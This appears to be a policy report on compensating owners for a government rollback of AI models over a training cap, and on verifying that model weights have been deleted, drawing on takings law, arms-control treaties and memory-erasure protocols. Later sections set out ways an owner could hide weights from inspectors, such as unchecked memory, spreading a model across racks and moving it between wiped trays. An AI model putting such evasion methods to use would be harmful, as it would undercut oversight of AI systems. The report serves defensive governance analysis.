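A rollback would cost the companies that own the models money, and some would probably sue. Most legal systems let a government restrict what people do with their property without paying them, but require payment if it takes the property away. A ban on a lawfully trained model is close to the boundary between the two. The US government could probably ban the use of over-cap models without paying, but it would have a weaker case for refusing compensation if it seized the weights or ordered owners to delete them.

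### Restricting property and taking it

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas for about $10,000. Kansas then banned alcohol, which left the building worth at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court refused compensation, reasoning that a state does not take property when it forbids a use it considers harmful to the community.

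The U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) extended this approach to goods that people already held. Traders owned Native American artefacts containing feathers from birds killed before the law protected them. Federal rules let the traders keep, transport, give away or bequeath the artefacts, but not sell them. The court found no taking, because the traders kept most of their rights, and it called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a claim. It also accepted a practical reason for the ban. Nobody could reliably tell old feathers from new ones, so a legal trade in old feathers would have helped poachers sell new ones. A government could make the same argument about AI models if developers could pass off new models as old.

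A restriction can still go so far that it amounts to a taking. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and a later law stopped him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Supreme Court held that a state must pay if it removes all economic use of land, unless older legal principles already ruled that use out. If some value remains, even 5 per cent, courts normally follow the Penn Central case of 1978 and weigh the restriction's economic impact on the owner, its interference with the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

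Courts don't do this weighing when the government physically takes goods. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47 per cent in one year. The U.S. Supreme Court found a taking, even though the growers were entitled to any profit left over from the government's sales. It contrasted this with rules on how goods are used, and said owners of movable goods should expect that such rules might make them worthless. It held that compensation is normally the market value at the time of the taking.

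### Are model weights property?

The most important case for AI companies is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent over $23.6 million on safety data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data to assess competitors' products, and to publish some of it. This would be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before or after that period.

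Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights qualify as trade secrets but probably can't be copyrighted, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author. Publishing a trade secret ends its protection, so Meta, which released Llama 3.1's weights, would have a much weaker claim to compensation for that model than OpenAI would for a closed one.

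The Monsanto ruling also gives legislators a reason to state in the law that any exemption for existing models is temporary or revocable. If the law said that these models may stay in use indefinitely, owners could treat that as a promise and demand payment if a later government withdrew the exemption.

AI companies have begun to make such claims. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data, alleging that the law takes trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any actual secret. Musser expects more cases of this kind as disclosure rules become more detailed.

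### The bump-stock cases

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017. The government then classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without compensation.

Bump stock owners sued and at first lost. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court reasoned that Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, before these bump stocks existed, so their owners had never had a right to keep them if a valid interpretation of that ban covered them. The court expressly did not decide whether a new ban on possession, or an order to destroy goods, would be a taking.

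In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule banning them, which revived the compensation claims. The manufacturer Slide Fire says it destroyed more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $100 million in all. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed Slide Fire to seek compensation for the devices, the cost of destroying them and the lost use of its patents. The judge rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy goods cannot be a physical taking.

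That ruling only lets the case continue. In August the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal by other owners in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US* (2026) because the lower court had not finished with the case. Judges also disagree. The Court of Federal Claims itself had dismissed the first claims in 2019, reasoning that a government may ban dangerous goods without paying their owners. A federal district court also found that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking, according to Inverse Condemnation (2026), a property law blog.

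In the June ruling, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims also wrote that Congress exempted machine guns owned before 1986 partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The court's evidence is thin, mostly general complaints in Congress about how officials enforced gun laws, but its reasoning is sensible. The MIRI draft agreement would similarly avoid most such claims by letting owners keep running old models. Scher and colleagues accept that it would still impose costs on industry and financial markets. Most of those costs would be lost business prospects, which American courts rarely compensate.

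### A ban on use, custody and deletion

If Congress banned only the sale of access to over-cap models, the feather case would be a close precedent, because the owner would keep the weights and could still use them for research. A ban on all use, even inside the company, would be riskier for the government, because the owner could claim a total loss under the Lucas rule. Judges disagree about whether that rule covers trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that forced them to disclose their ingredients. Musser recounts that one appeals judge applied the Lucas rule and another thought it covered only land, though both ruled for the companies. A government could weaken the claim by leaving the model some value, such as by letting the owner use it again if the cap ends. The government would then probably win, since the ban would be a general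 safety rule and companies would struggle to argue that AI regulation surprised them.

Custody could cost a government more than a ban, even if it hurts the owner less. If officials take the weights, the raisin case suggests that the government would have to pay, and that promising the owner a share of the revenue would only reduce the amount. A custodian that kept the service running for all customers might owe very little. The government could instead leave the weights on the company's servers and require official consent to run them, which a court might treat as a restriction on use.

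The outcome of a deletion order is the hardest to predict, because the government would gain nothing from the weights but the owner would lose them completely. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to destroy property without compensation. In 1928 it let Virginia make landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, and in 1952 it denied oil companies compensation for depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Those precedents fit the deletion of a model that is about to cause serious harm much better than a rollback based on training compute, especially one with a year's notice. The FTC's deletion orders don't settle the question, since the companies had agreed to them.

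*McCutchen v. United States* suggests a precaution that Congress could take well before it agreed on a cap. If a law already authorised officials to withdraw any model above a stated size without payment, a developer who later trained such a model would own it subject to that condition. The law would have to be specific, because *McCutchen* distinguishes the machine-gun ban, which describes how the weapon works, from broad laws that merely let an agency regulate in future. The law would not apply to models that developers had already trained.

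### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign investors may also be able to sue under investment treaties. There are more than 2,000 of these, and they usually let an investor from one country bring a claim against another country's government before an arbitration tribunal. The treaties require compensation for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps legal title but loses nearly all of the investment's value or nearly all control over it. Governments usually reply with the police-powers defence, under which a state owes nothing for genuine, non-discriminatory regulation that protects the public.

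The defence has often worked. Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, sought about $970 million after California banned a methanol-based petrol additive that had polluted groundwater. In 2005 the tribunal rejected the claim and held that such regulation is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt it. In 2010 the American company Chemtura lost a case against Canada, which had ended the use of Chemtura's insecticide lindane on health and environmental grounds. The tribunal also found that Chemtura had lost too small a part of its Canadian business for the loss to count as expropriation.

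Philip Morris challenged two Uruguayan rules. One required health warnings on 80 per cent of each cigarette packet, and the other allowed only a single variety per brand, which had led the company to withdraw seven of its 13 varieties. In 2016 the tribunal accepted the police-powers defence and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

A government with a training cap could rely on these decisions if it treated domestic and foreign models alike. Its defence would be weaker if it chose a cap that removed a foreign company's model and narrowly spared a domestic one. The defence is also weaker when a state takes the property itself. In 2000 a tribunal awarded $16 million to the American owners of a Costa Rican estate, although Costa Rica had taken the land to protect wildlife. Taking custody of a model would be closer to that case than to the cigarette case.

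American companies cannot use investment treaties against their own government, but some of their foreign shareholders could. South Korea's SK Telecom and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC have both invested in Anthropic, and US trade agreements with both countries allow investor claims. Each shareholder could recover only its own loss. Under the Korean agreement, non-discriminatory safety rules count as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of the United Arab Emirates, which have invested in OpenAI, have no comparable agreement to rely on.

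American developers could in turn sue South Korea if it banned their models. They would need an investment there, such as a subsidiary or a data centre, and selling access from California might not be enough. The United States has no treaty of this kind with Britain, France or Germany. A company might move its ownership to a country that has one with them, but it would have to do so early. In 2015 a tribunal refused to hear a Philip Morris claim against Australia because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong owner after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes.

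### Germany's nuclear phase-out and European property law

Germany's nuclear policy shows how expensive a reversal can be. In 2010 parliament extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, it closed eight of the 17 reactors and set deadlines for closing the rest, the last in 2022.

In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. It upheld most of the law but required compensation for investments that operators had made relying on the 2010 extension and for some production rights that an earlier law had guaranteed. The Swedish state company Vattenfall had also brought a treaty claim for €4.7 billion. In 2021 Germany settled all the disputes for about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million.

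The state compensated the operators largely because it had broken specific promises to them. AI developers have no such promise now, but a law that exempted their models for a fixed number of years would give them one.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that deprives people of property must normally pay them an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls how the property is used, it must strike a fair balance, and compensation is only one consideration. When Britain banned handguns after the Dunblane school shooting of 1996, it paid owners and dealers for their guns. The European Court of Human Rights treated the ban as a control of use and rejected a dealer's claim for lost future business. A ban on running a model would probably also count as a control of use, while a deletion order could count as either control or deprivation.

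### What is a withdrawn model worth?

If a government has to pay, the amount depends heavily on how a court values the model. Suppose a company spent $1 billion to train a model that earns $4 billion a year after running costs. A better model would replace it in nine months without a cap, but the original would stay in demand for five years under a cap that exempted it.

| Basis of the award | Calculation | Award |
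|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | | $1 billion |
| Earnings if there had been no cap | $4 billion × 0.75 | $3 billion |
| Earnings as an exempt model under the cap | $4 billion × 5 | $20 billion |

Discounting future earnings at 10 per cent a year would reduce the largest award to about $15 billion, still five times the middle one. The largest award is so much higher because the cap would protect the model from better competitors for more than four years.

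American law generally excludes from compensation any value that the government's project creates. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land to reroute a railway line that a new reservoir would flood. Nearby land prices had risen since the government approved the project, and the Supreme Court held that owners could not claim the increase on land that the project had probably included from the start. Applied to the model, this rule would exclude the extra years of earnings and leave an award of about $3 billion.

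The rule best protects a government that adopts the cap and the rollback together. Suppose a government instead exempts the model, then decides two years later to withdraw it. The owner would claim three more years of earnings, or $12 billion, and argue that the rollback was a new project. The government would reply that without the cap, the model would by then have been obsolete for more than a year and worth almost nothing. Its argument would be much stronger if the law had set an end date for the exemption from the start.

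Even $3 billion may be too high. Some of the earnings come from the company's brand, staff and chips, which it would keep. American courts also refuse to compensate owners for a business that fails because the government took its property. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims cites a farming family that was paid for land that became an army testing ground, but not for the corn-canning business it lost as a result. If the company could earn $2.5 billion a year from a permitted model instead, its loss over nine months would be about $1.1 billion.

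Another argument for paying less is that the companies built their models from other people's work. Senator Sanders has argued that they took writing, art and code without permission, and that the resulting wealth should benefit everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, objected that Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies conflicts with the Takings Clause. Even if the government compensated the owner, writers and artists could still pursue their own claims against the company.

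### Paying to win consent

A government might choose to pay even when no court would require it to. A company that expects compensation has less reason to fight the cap in the legislature or to hide a copy of its model. A payment procedure also helps protect the law from being struck down. Musser notes that the Massachusetts tobacco law was struck down because it offered no compensation, whereas the Supreme Court accepted the arbitration scheme in the Monsanto case. State laws are at greater risk because owners can normally sue the federal government for payment afterwards, so courts have no need to block a federal law.

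The price of a buyout would also depend on its timing. Before a cap, the owner in the example might sell for about $3 billion. Once the model had a secure five-year exemption, the owner would have little reason to accept less than the roughly $15 billion it expected to earn.

An auction can keep compensation down. Germany invited owners of hard-coal power plants to bid for closure payments, and accepted bids worth about €317 million for 4.8 gigawatts of capacity in the first round in 2020. It lowered the maximum price over time, and owners who held out risked an order to close without payment. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, which was only about five years old, was among the first to win. An auction of AI models would have far fewer bidders, so a payment that shrank every few months would probably put more pressure on owners than competition would.

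### Does promised payment reward racing?

Promising compensation in advance encourages developers to build models that the government will then have to pay for. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation invest too much in land that the government may take, because they ignore the risk that their investment will be wasted. The earlier rule for when it pays to train early leads to the same result if the award is counted as part of the developer's gain. If training a model cost $1 billion and the developer saw a 50 per cent chance of a $3 billion award, the expected award of $1.5 billion would justify the run even if nobody ever used the model.

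As with exemptions, the simplest remedy is to set the cut-off on the day of the announcement and pay nothing for later models. The government could also limit payment to documented training costs. A developer could not then profit from the award alone, although it might still hurry to train a model it could sell in the meantime.

Limiting compensation to a model's cost has two drawbacks. An owner who expects to earn $3 billion from a model that cost $1 billion may not willingly give it up for $1 billion. And if a court finds that the government has taken property, Congress cannot limit the award to cost, because the Constitution entitles the owner to market value. The limit is safest for payments the government chooses to make, such as those accompanying a ban on use. If the government orders deletion, it may have to pay more than cost.

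## What does the destruction of weapons stockpiles show?

States have several times agreed to destroy weapons they already owned, and some have let their rivals watch the destruction. These agreements show that governments can give up expensive assets that were lawful when they acquired them. But most of the agreements covered large objects that inspectors could count, while model weights are easy to copy and hide.

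### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and has no exemption for old stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members comply.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention to first declare the quantity of each chemical, the coordinates and layout of each store, and the type and number of munitions. The state must also report significant transfers to or from other countries since 1946. Nothing may then leave a store except for destruction. The owner may maintain the weapons but not refill or modify them. A law on AI could similarly let owners run an over-cap model during a phase-out but not train it further.

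Inspectors count the stock, take samples and attach seals and tags that reveal tampering. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, which covers the later steps, requires the state to notify inspectors at least four hours before each shipment leaves for the destruction plant. At the plant, they check the delivery against the inventory, then watch in person and with instruments as workers destroy the chemicals and mutilate the metal parts. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirms the amount destroyed. States choose their own methods, but they may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

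The convention set these deadlines for the most dangerous weapons.

| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1 per cent |
| April 2002 | 20 per cent |
| April 2004 | 45 per cent |
| April 2007 | 100 per cent |

States could get an extension to April 2012 at the latest to destroy their chemical weapons. By then they had destroyed about 73 per cent of the declared stocks, according to Chemistry World, but the United States, Russia, Libya and Iraq had not finished. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* reports that members reaffirmed the deadline but did not declare the states that missed it in violation. The United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its most dangerous weapons, according to figures cited by the Arms Control Association. It destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, 11 years late. That brought the total destruction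 verified by inspectors since 1997 to 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023).

The work was also expensive. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, says the official American estimate rose from $15 billion in 1998 to $24 billion in 2001. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) cites an arms control advocate's estimate of around $40 billion for the whole programme, which is about $1.3 million for each of the 31,500 tons that the GAO counted. Much of the money and time went on destroying toxic chemicals safely. A rollback of AI models would not need a decade, because deleting a file takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but finding every copy would be hard.

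The OPCW certified only the destruction of declared stocks. SpaceWar noted in July 2023 that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. Syria shows how a state can keep chemical weapons despite careful inspection by making a false declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them by June 2014, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that contractors had destroyed the last of them. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible.

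Syria amended its declaration many times, and inspectors had doubted it since 2014, partly because their samples contained traces of undeclared agents. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in the programme. A hidden copy of an AI model would leave no chemical traces for inspectors to find.

### The INF Treaty

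The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them (1,846 Soviet and 846 American) between 1988 and 1991. They first exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors then spent two months visiting about 160 sites and found that the lists were generally accurate.

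The two sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months and the rest within three years. They did not have to destroy equal numbers at each step, but both had to reach zero, a principle Richter calls "reciprocity of results". A ceiling before the final phase limited how far either side could lag behind.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed crews to burn or blow up the missile stages. They crushed the front sections and cut launchers in two away from the joints, so that nobody could bolt them back together. In the first six months, each side could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them. Inspectors from the other side counted the items, watched the destruction and signed a written confirmation. According to a history of the American inspection agency, also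 published by the Federation, US inspectors observed every Soviet elimination.

The treaty also banned new production. For up to 13 years, each side could station as many as 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that looked like a banned one. The inspectors there therefore weighed and measured large vehicles leaving the plant, and they could look inside some of the containers.

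Even this system missed some missiles. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed them all, but in March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some too. The Soviet Union had given 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). This may not have broken the treaty, which covered only American and Soviet weapons, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out. In his statement *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Congressman Hyde treated the late discovery as a warning about verification in general.

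The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and the treaty lapsed that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Longer monitoring at Votkinsk would probably not have settled the dispute, because Votkinsk made ballistic missiles. The two countries had destroyed their old missiles but kept the engineers and industry to build new ones.

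### Lists of named ships

The Washington Naval Treaty listed 70 large warships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep. It also named older ships to be scrapped. Navies had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping it. They could sink it, break it up or, in a few cases, turn it into a target ship. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but hiding a battleship would have been difficult.

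The treaty also limited changes to the ships that navies kept. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but generally could not fit bigger guns or thicker side armour. A rule for exempt AI models could similarly allow limited safety repairs but generally bar capability upgrades. A list of exempt models would have to identify each file by its hash, since a company can release new weights under an old product name.

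The naval limits lasted less than 15 years. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed this treaty and several later ones and found that none defined conditions for ending its restrictions altogether. That omission matters more if states delete models, because they might lift a cap later but could not recover the weights. Similar worries about losing something useful have helped preserve the last known stocks of smallpox virus.

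### Would the same methods work on model weights?

Inspectors could count missiles and shells, and each one was hard to hide or replace. An SS-20, a Soviet missile covered by the INF Treaty, weighed about 37 tonnes. By contrast, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in about 11 minutes.

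Copying also defeats the usual method of auditing a stockpile, which is to check that

initial stock + production − destruction = remaining stock

Inspectors can use a factory's purchases of raw materials to estimate its production of chemical weapons. If the remaining stock is too small, somebody has diverted some of it. Copying an AI model uses no raw material and need not appear in any purchase record, so the owner can make a copy that auditors never count.

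A small omission also matters far more for models than for missiles. The Soviet Union gave away 72 of the 311 known SS-23 missiles, about 23 per cent, so destroying the other 239 still removed most of the threat. If a company deletes 99 of its 100 copies of a model, it can replace them all by copying the one that remains.

Production is easier to watch because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments can identify the likely sites. But data centres pose a worse version of the Votkinsk problem, since the same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a chip cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection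 rules would need constant revision, and that companies pay senior AI engineers several times what international inspectors earn.

It would be hard to arrange for the United States and China to give up models of similar value. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,000 more missiles than the United States, but in return the United States gave up missiles in Europe that could quickly reach important Soviet targets. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight. If both countries deleted their closed models, the United States would give up its lead, while Chinese companies could keep using downloaded copies of the open-weight models. The United States would probably want something else in return, such as tighter limits on China's chips.

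Deleted models would also be much quicker to replace than warships or missiles. A battleship took around three years to build. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which would be enough time for several such runs if the chips were available.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how quickly a country outside it could build a large data centre. That is reasonable protection against an outsider starting from nothing. But a member that already had data centres could replace a deleted model within a month or two of leaving, unless it first had to give up its large clusters, as the MIRI draft requires.

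### What an AI agreement could borrow

Declarations would still be useful for AI, though nobody could fully verify them. Each owner could list every copy of an over-cap model, including backups, compressed versions and partly trained ones, and everyone who had ever received one. The SS-23 case shows why the list should include transfers made before the agreement. Developers often supply models through other companies' cloud services, so a list limited to their own servers could miss working copies. If inspectors later found an undeclared copy, they could prove a violation without showing that the model was dangerous. Employees would also know what their company had told the government, so they could more easily report a lie.

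A schedule for deleting AI models should set targets in numbers of models, not percentages of copies, because deleting half of a model's copies achieves nothing. The chemical convention's small first target is still worth imitating. Governments could begin with an obsolete model, so that a mistake would do little harm, and move on to the strongest models once inspectors and owners trusted the procedure. Rival countries could delete comparable models on the same day, with each other's inspectors present. As under the INF Treaty, inspectors could record facts and leave judgements about compliance to governments.

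The number of countries in a treaty affects who should inspect. Across 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. An American–Chinese deal could therefore start with mutual inspections, but a wider treaty would probably need its own inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally, such as Syria, which Russia protected.

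The INF Treaty also suggests focusing on what inspectors can count. It required the destruction of missiles but not of their nuclear warheads, which crews could remove first. A warhead was of little use as an intermediate-range weapon without a missile to carry it. For AI, chips are easier to count than copies of weights, and Scher and colleagues base their verification on chips.

The comparison with missiles is limited because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Compressed to 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 405 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The MIRI draft leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored. Chip controls could prevent a hidden model from serving millions of customers or running as a large swarm, but they would not stop someone from running it on one unmonitored server.

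## Can anyone verify that weights have been deleted?

Inspectors may be able to prove that a particular machine no longer holds a model, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy exists anywhere. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single drive. The best open-weight models are about that size, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett of MIRI. Training also creates many copies, because developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Barnett concludes that even a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince other states of it.

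"Verified deletion" could mean that one device is empty, that every site the owner has declared is empty, or that no copy exists anywhere. A law that simply orders deletion needs the last of these. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of AI verification. Finding one hidden copy proves a violation, but inspectors who find only empty drives can't rule out a copy elsewhere.

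### Proving that one device is empty

An inspector can't rely on a computer's own report that a file is gone, because the owner may have altered the software that produces the report. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by filling the computer's memory with other data. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010 as a way to clear malware from small devices. A simple version has four steps.

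1. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting what was there. Random data can't be compressed, so no room remains for anything else.
3. The inspector asks for the contents of blocks chosen at random.
4. The inspector compares the answers with the data sent.

If the device secretly keeps a fraction f of its memory for a model, it must throw away that fraction of the random data. Its chance of passing r challenges is then:

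(1 − f)ʳ

A model that filled 40 per cent of the memory would go undetected through 20 challenges about once in 27,000 attempts. Perito and Tsudik's own version used one checksum of all the data instead. The key needed to compute it arrived last, so the device could not start early and discard data as it went.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The inspector must know how much memory the device has, since a device with a hidden terabyte could store all the random data and the model too. The device must also get no outside help, or a second computer could hold the random data and supply the answers. Early protocols prevented this by jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that jamming can fail and is illegal on some frequencies, and proposed timing the answers instead,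 since a distant helper cannot reply fast enough. Trujillo-Rasua also proved that no protocol of this kind works unless the helper is some minimum distance from the inspector.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three timed protocols and proves limits on a cheater's chance of success. In two of them, the inspector sends only a short random seed, and the device uses it to compute the data that fills its memory. This avoids a long transmission, but the device could cheat by discarding the data and recomputing whatever the inspector asks for. The protocols therefore make each value depend on many earlier ones, so that recomputing a missing value takes longer than the time allowed for an answer.

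These protocols work on real hardware, though so far mostly on tiny devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three cheap microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes. With the fastest settings, a run took between 1.3 and 31 seconds, but the quickest protocol guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The three timed protocols took 7 to 30 seconds for 8 kilobytes and used 71 challenges, enough to guarantee that the device had erased 90 per cent of its memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. None of the seven is designed to prevent forensic recovery of old data. To prevent that, an owner would have to destroy the hardware.

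### From one device to a data centre

The engineering firm Amodo Design tested the seed method on an AI server with Nvidia's H200 chips. From those tests, samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that clearing the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Clearing the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage as well would take more than 24 hours, because the disks write slowly once their fast cache is full. The drive used in the tests was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

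The cost would be modest. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million for a day, or about $140,000 for 43 minutes. An owner could also avoid waiting on the slow disks by shredding them in front of the inspectors, since disks cost far less than AI chips.

The owner would have to wipe everything at once, however. If inspectors cleared the trays one by one, the owner could move the model to a tray that was already cleared. Timing might reveal whether a server was fetching its answers from another machine. Cankaya, also at MIRI, writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to get data from another machine. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can detect this difference over a data centre's network. It is safer to disconnect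 the machines or fill them all at once.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a wipe must cover over 99.99 per cent of a server rack's memory. It assumes a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, in which a small model of 1 gigabyte would take up only 0.005 per cent of the memory. A trillion-parameter model would take up 5 per cent and be much easier to catch, but the owner could spread it over 1,000 racks, where it would take up only 0.005 per cent of each.

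The test can never cover all of a device's memory, because the device needs an operating system and drivers to run it. Amodo's engineers expect to get the untested part below 1 gigabyte. If 1 gigabyte were left on every tray, a data centre with 100,000 chips, four to a tray, would have about 25 terabytes of unchecked memory, enough for 25 copies of the model. Chips, drives and network switches also contain memory that their manufacturers do not fully document. Solid-state drives keep spare capacity, often 7 per cent or more, that the operating system can't address. For these reasons, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates memory wipes as possibly impractical.

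The owner's legitimate data also makes deletion hard to verify. A company ordered to delete one model still has permitted models, customer files and backups, which it must store somewhere during the wipe. Much of this data is encrypted, and encrypted weights look the same as encrypted customer files. A large cloud provider may hold an exabyte of such files, a million times the size of the model.

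Inspectors would also have to check that the file the owner deletes is the real model. They could compare its hash with one registered earlier, or run the file and see whether it reproduces answers that the public service gave. They would be wise to keep some of those answers so that, if a suspicious drive turned up years later, they could test whether the model on it gave the same ones.

### Destroying the key

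An owner could also make a model unreadable without overwriting it. If the weights exist only in encrypted form, anyone who wants to use them needs the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Destroying the key leaves a terabyte of meaningless data. The main advantage of this method is that it makes every copy of the encrypted file useless at once, so the owner wouldn't need to find the copies.

A key is even easier to copy than a model, so it would have to stay inside hardware that never reveals it. Current AI chips provide part of this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected area, using keys that the server's operating system never has. The chips also produce a signed record of the software they are running, which an outsider can check before sending them any secret.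 An inspector could use that record to confirm that only a program without an export function had ever had access to the key.

The inspector would then be trusting the chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to building chips that two rival states could both trust, because flaws that attackers plant during manufacturing are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. This is a smaller problem for a domestic law that covers a few companies, since the companies would have to subvert hardware that someone else made.

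Even with perfect hardware, destroying the encryption key doesn't prove that no one kept a copy of the weights from before they were encrypted. Developers have generally trained today's models on ordinary servers, where the weights were readable for months and were saved in many checkpoints and backups. Any of those copies that remain unencrypted would still work after the key was destroyed. Destroying the key would work much better for a model whose weights had been encrypted on secure hardware since the first day of training. In either case, copies of the encrypted file would survive, so anyone who later broke the encryption could recover the weights.

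### Checking that nobody runs the model

If inspectors cannot prove that the weights are gone, they could try to verify that nobody is using them. The usual proposal is to record what goes into and out of a data centre and then recompute a sample. In outline, Cankaya's version uses devices on the data centre's cables to hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching requests and answers in a sealed room at the site. Computers there rerun each request on the approved model and check that the answer is the same. Only the verdict leaves the room, so the inspectors never see the weights or the customers' messages.

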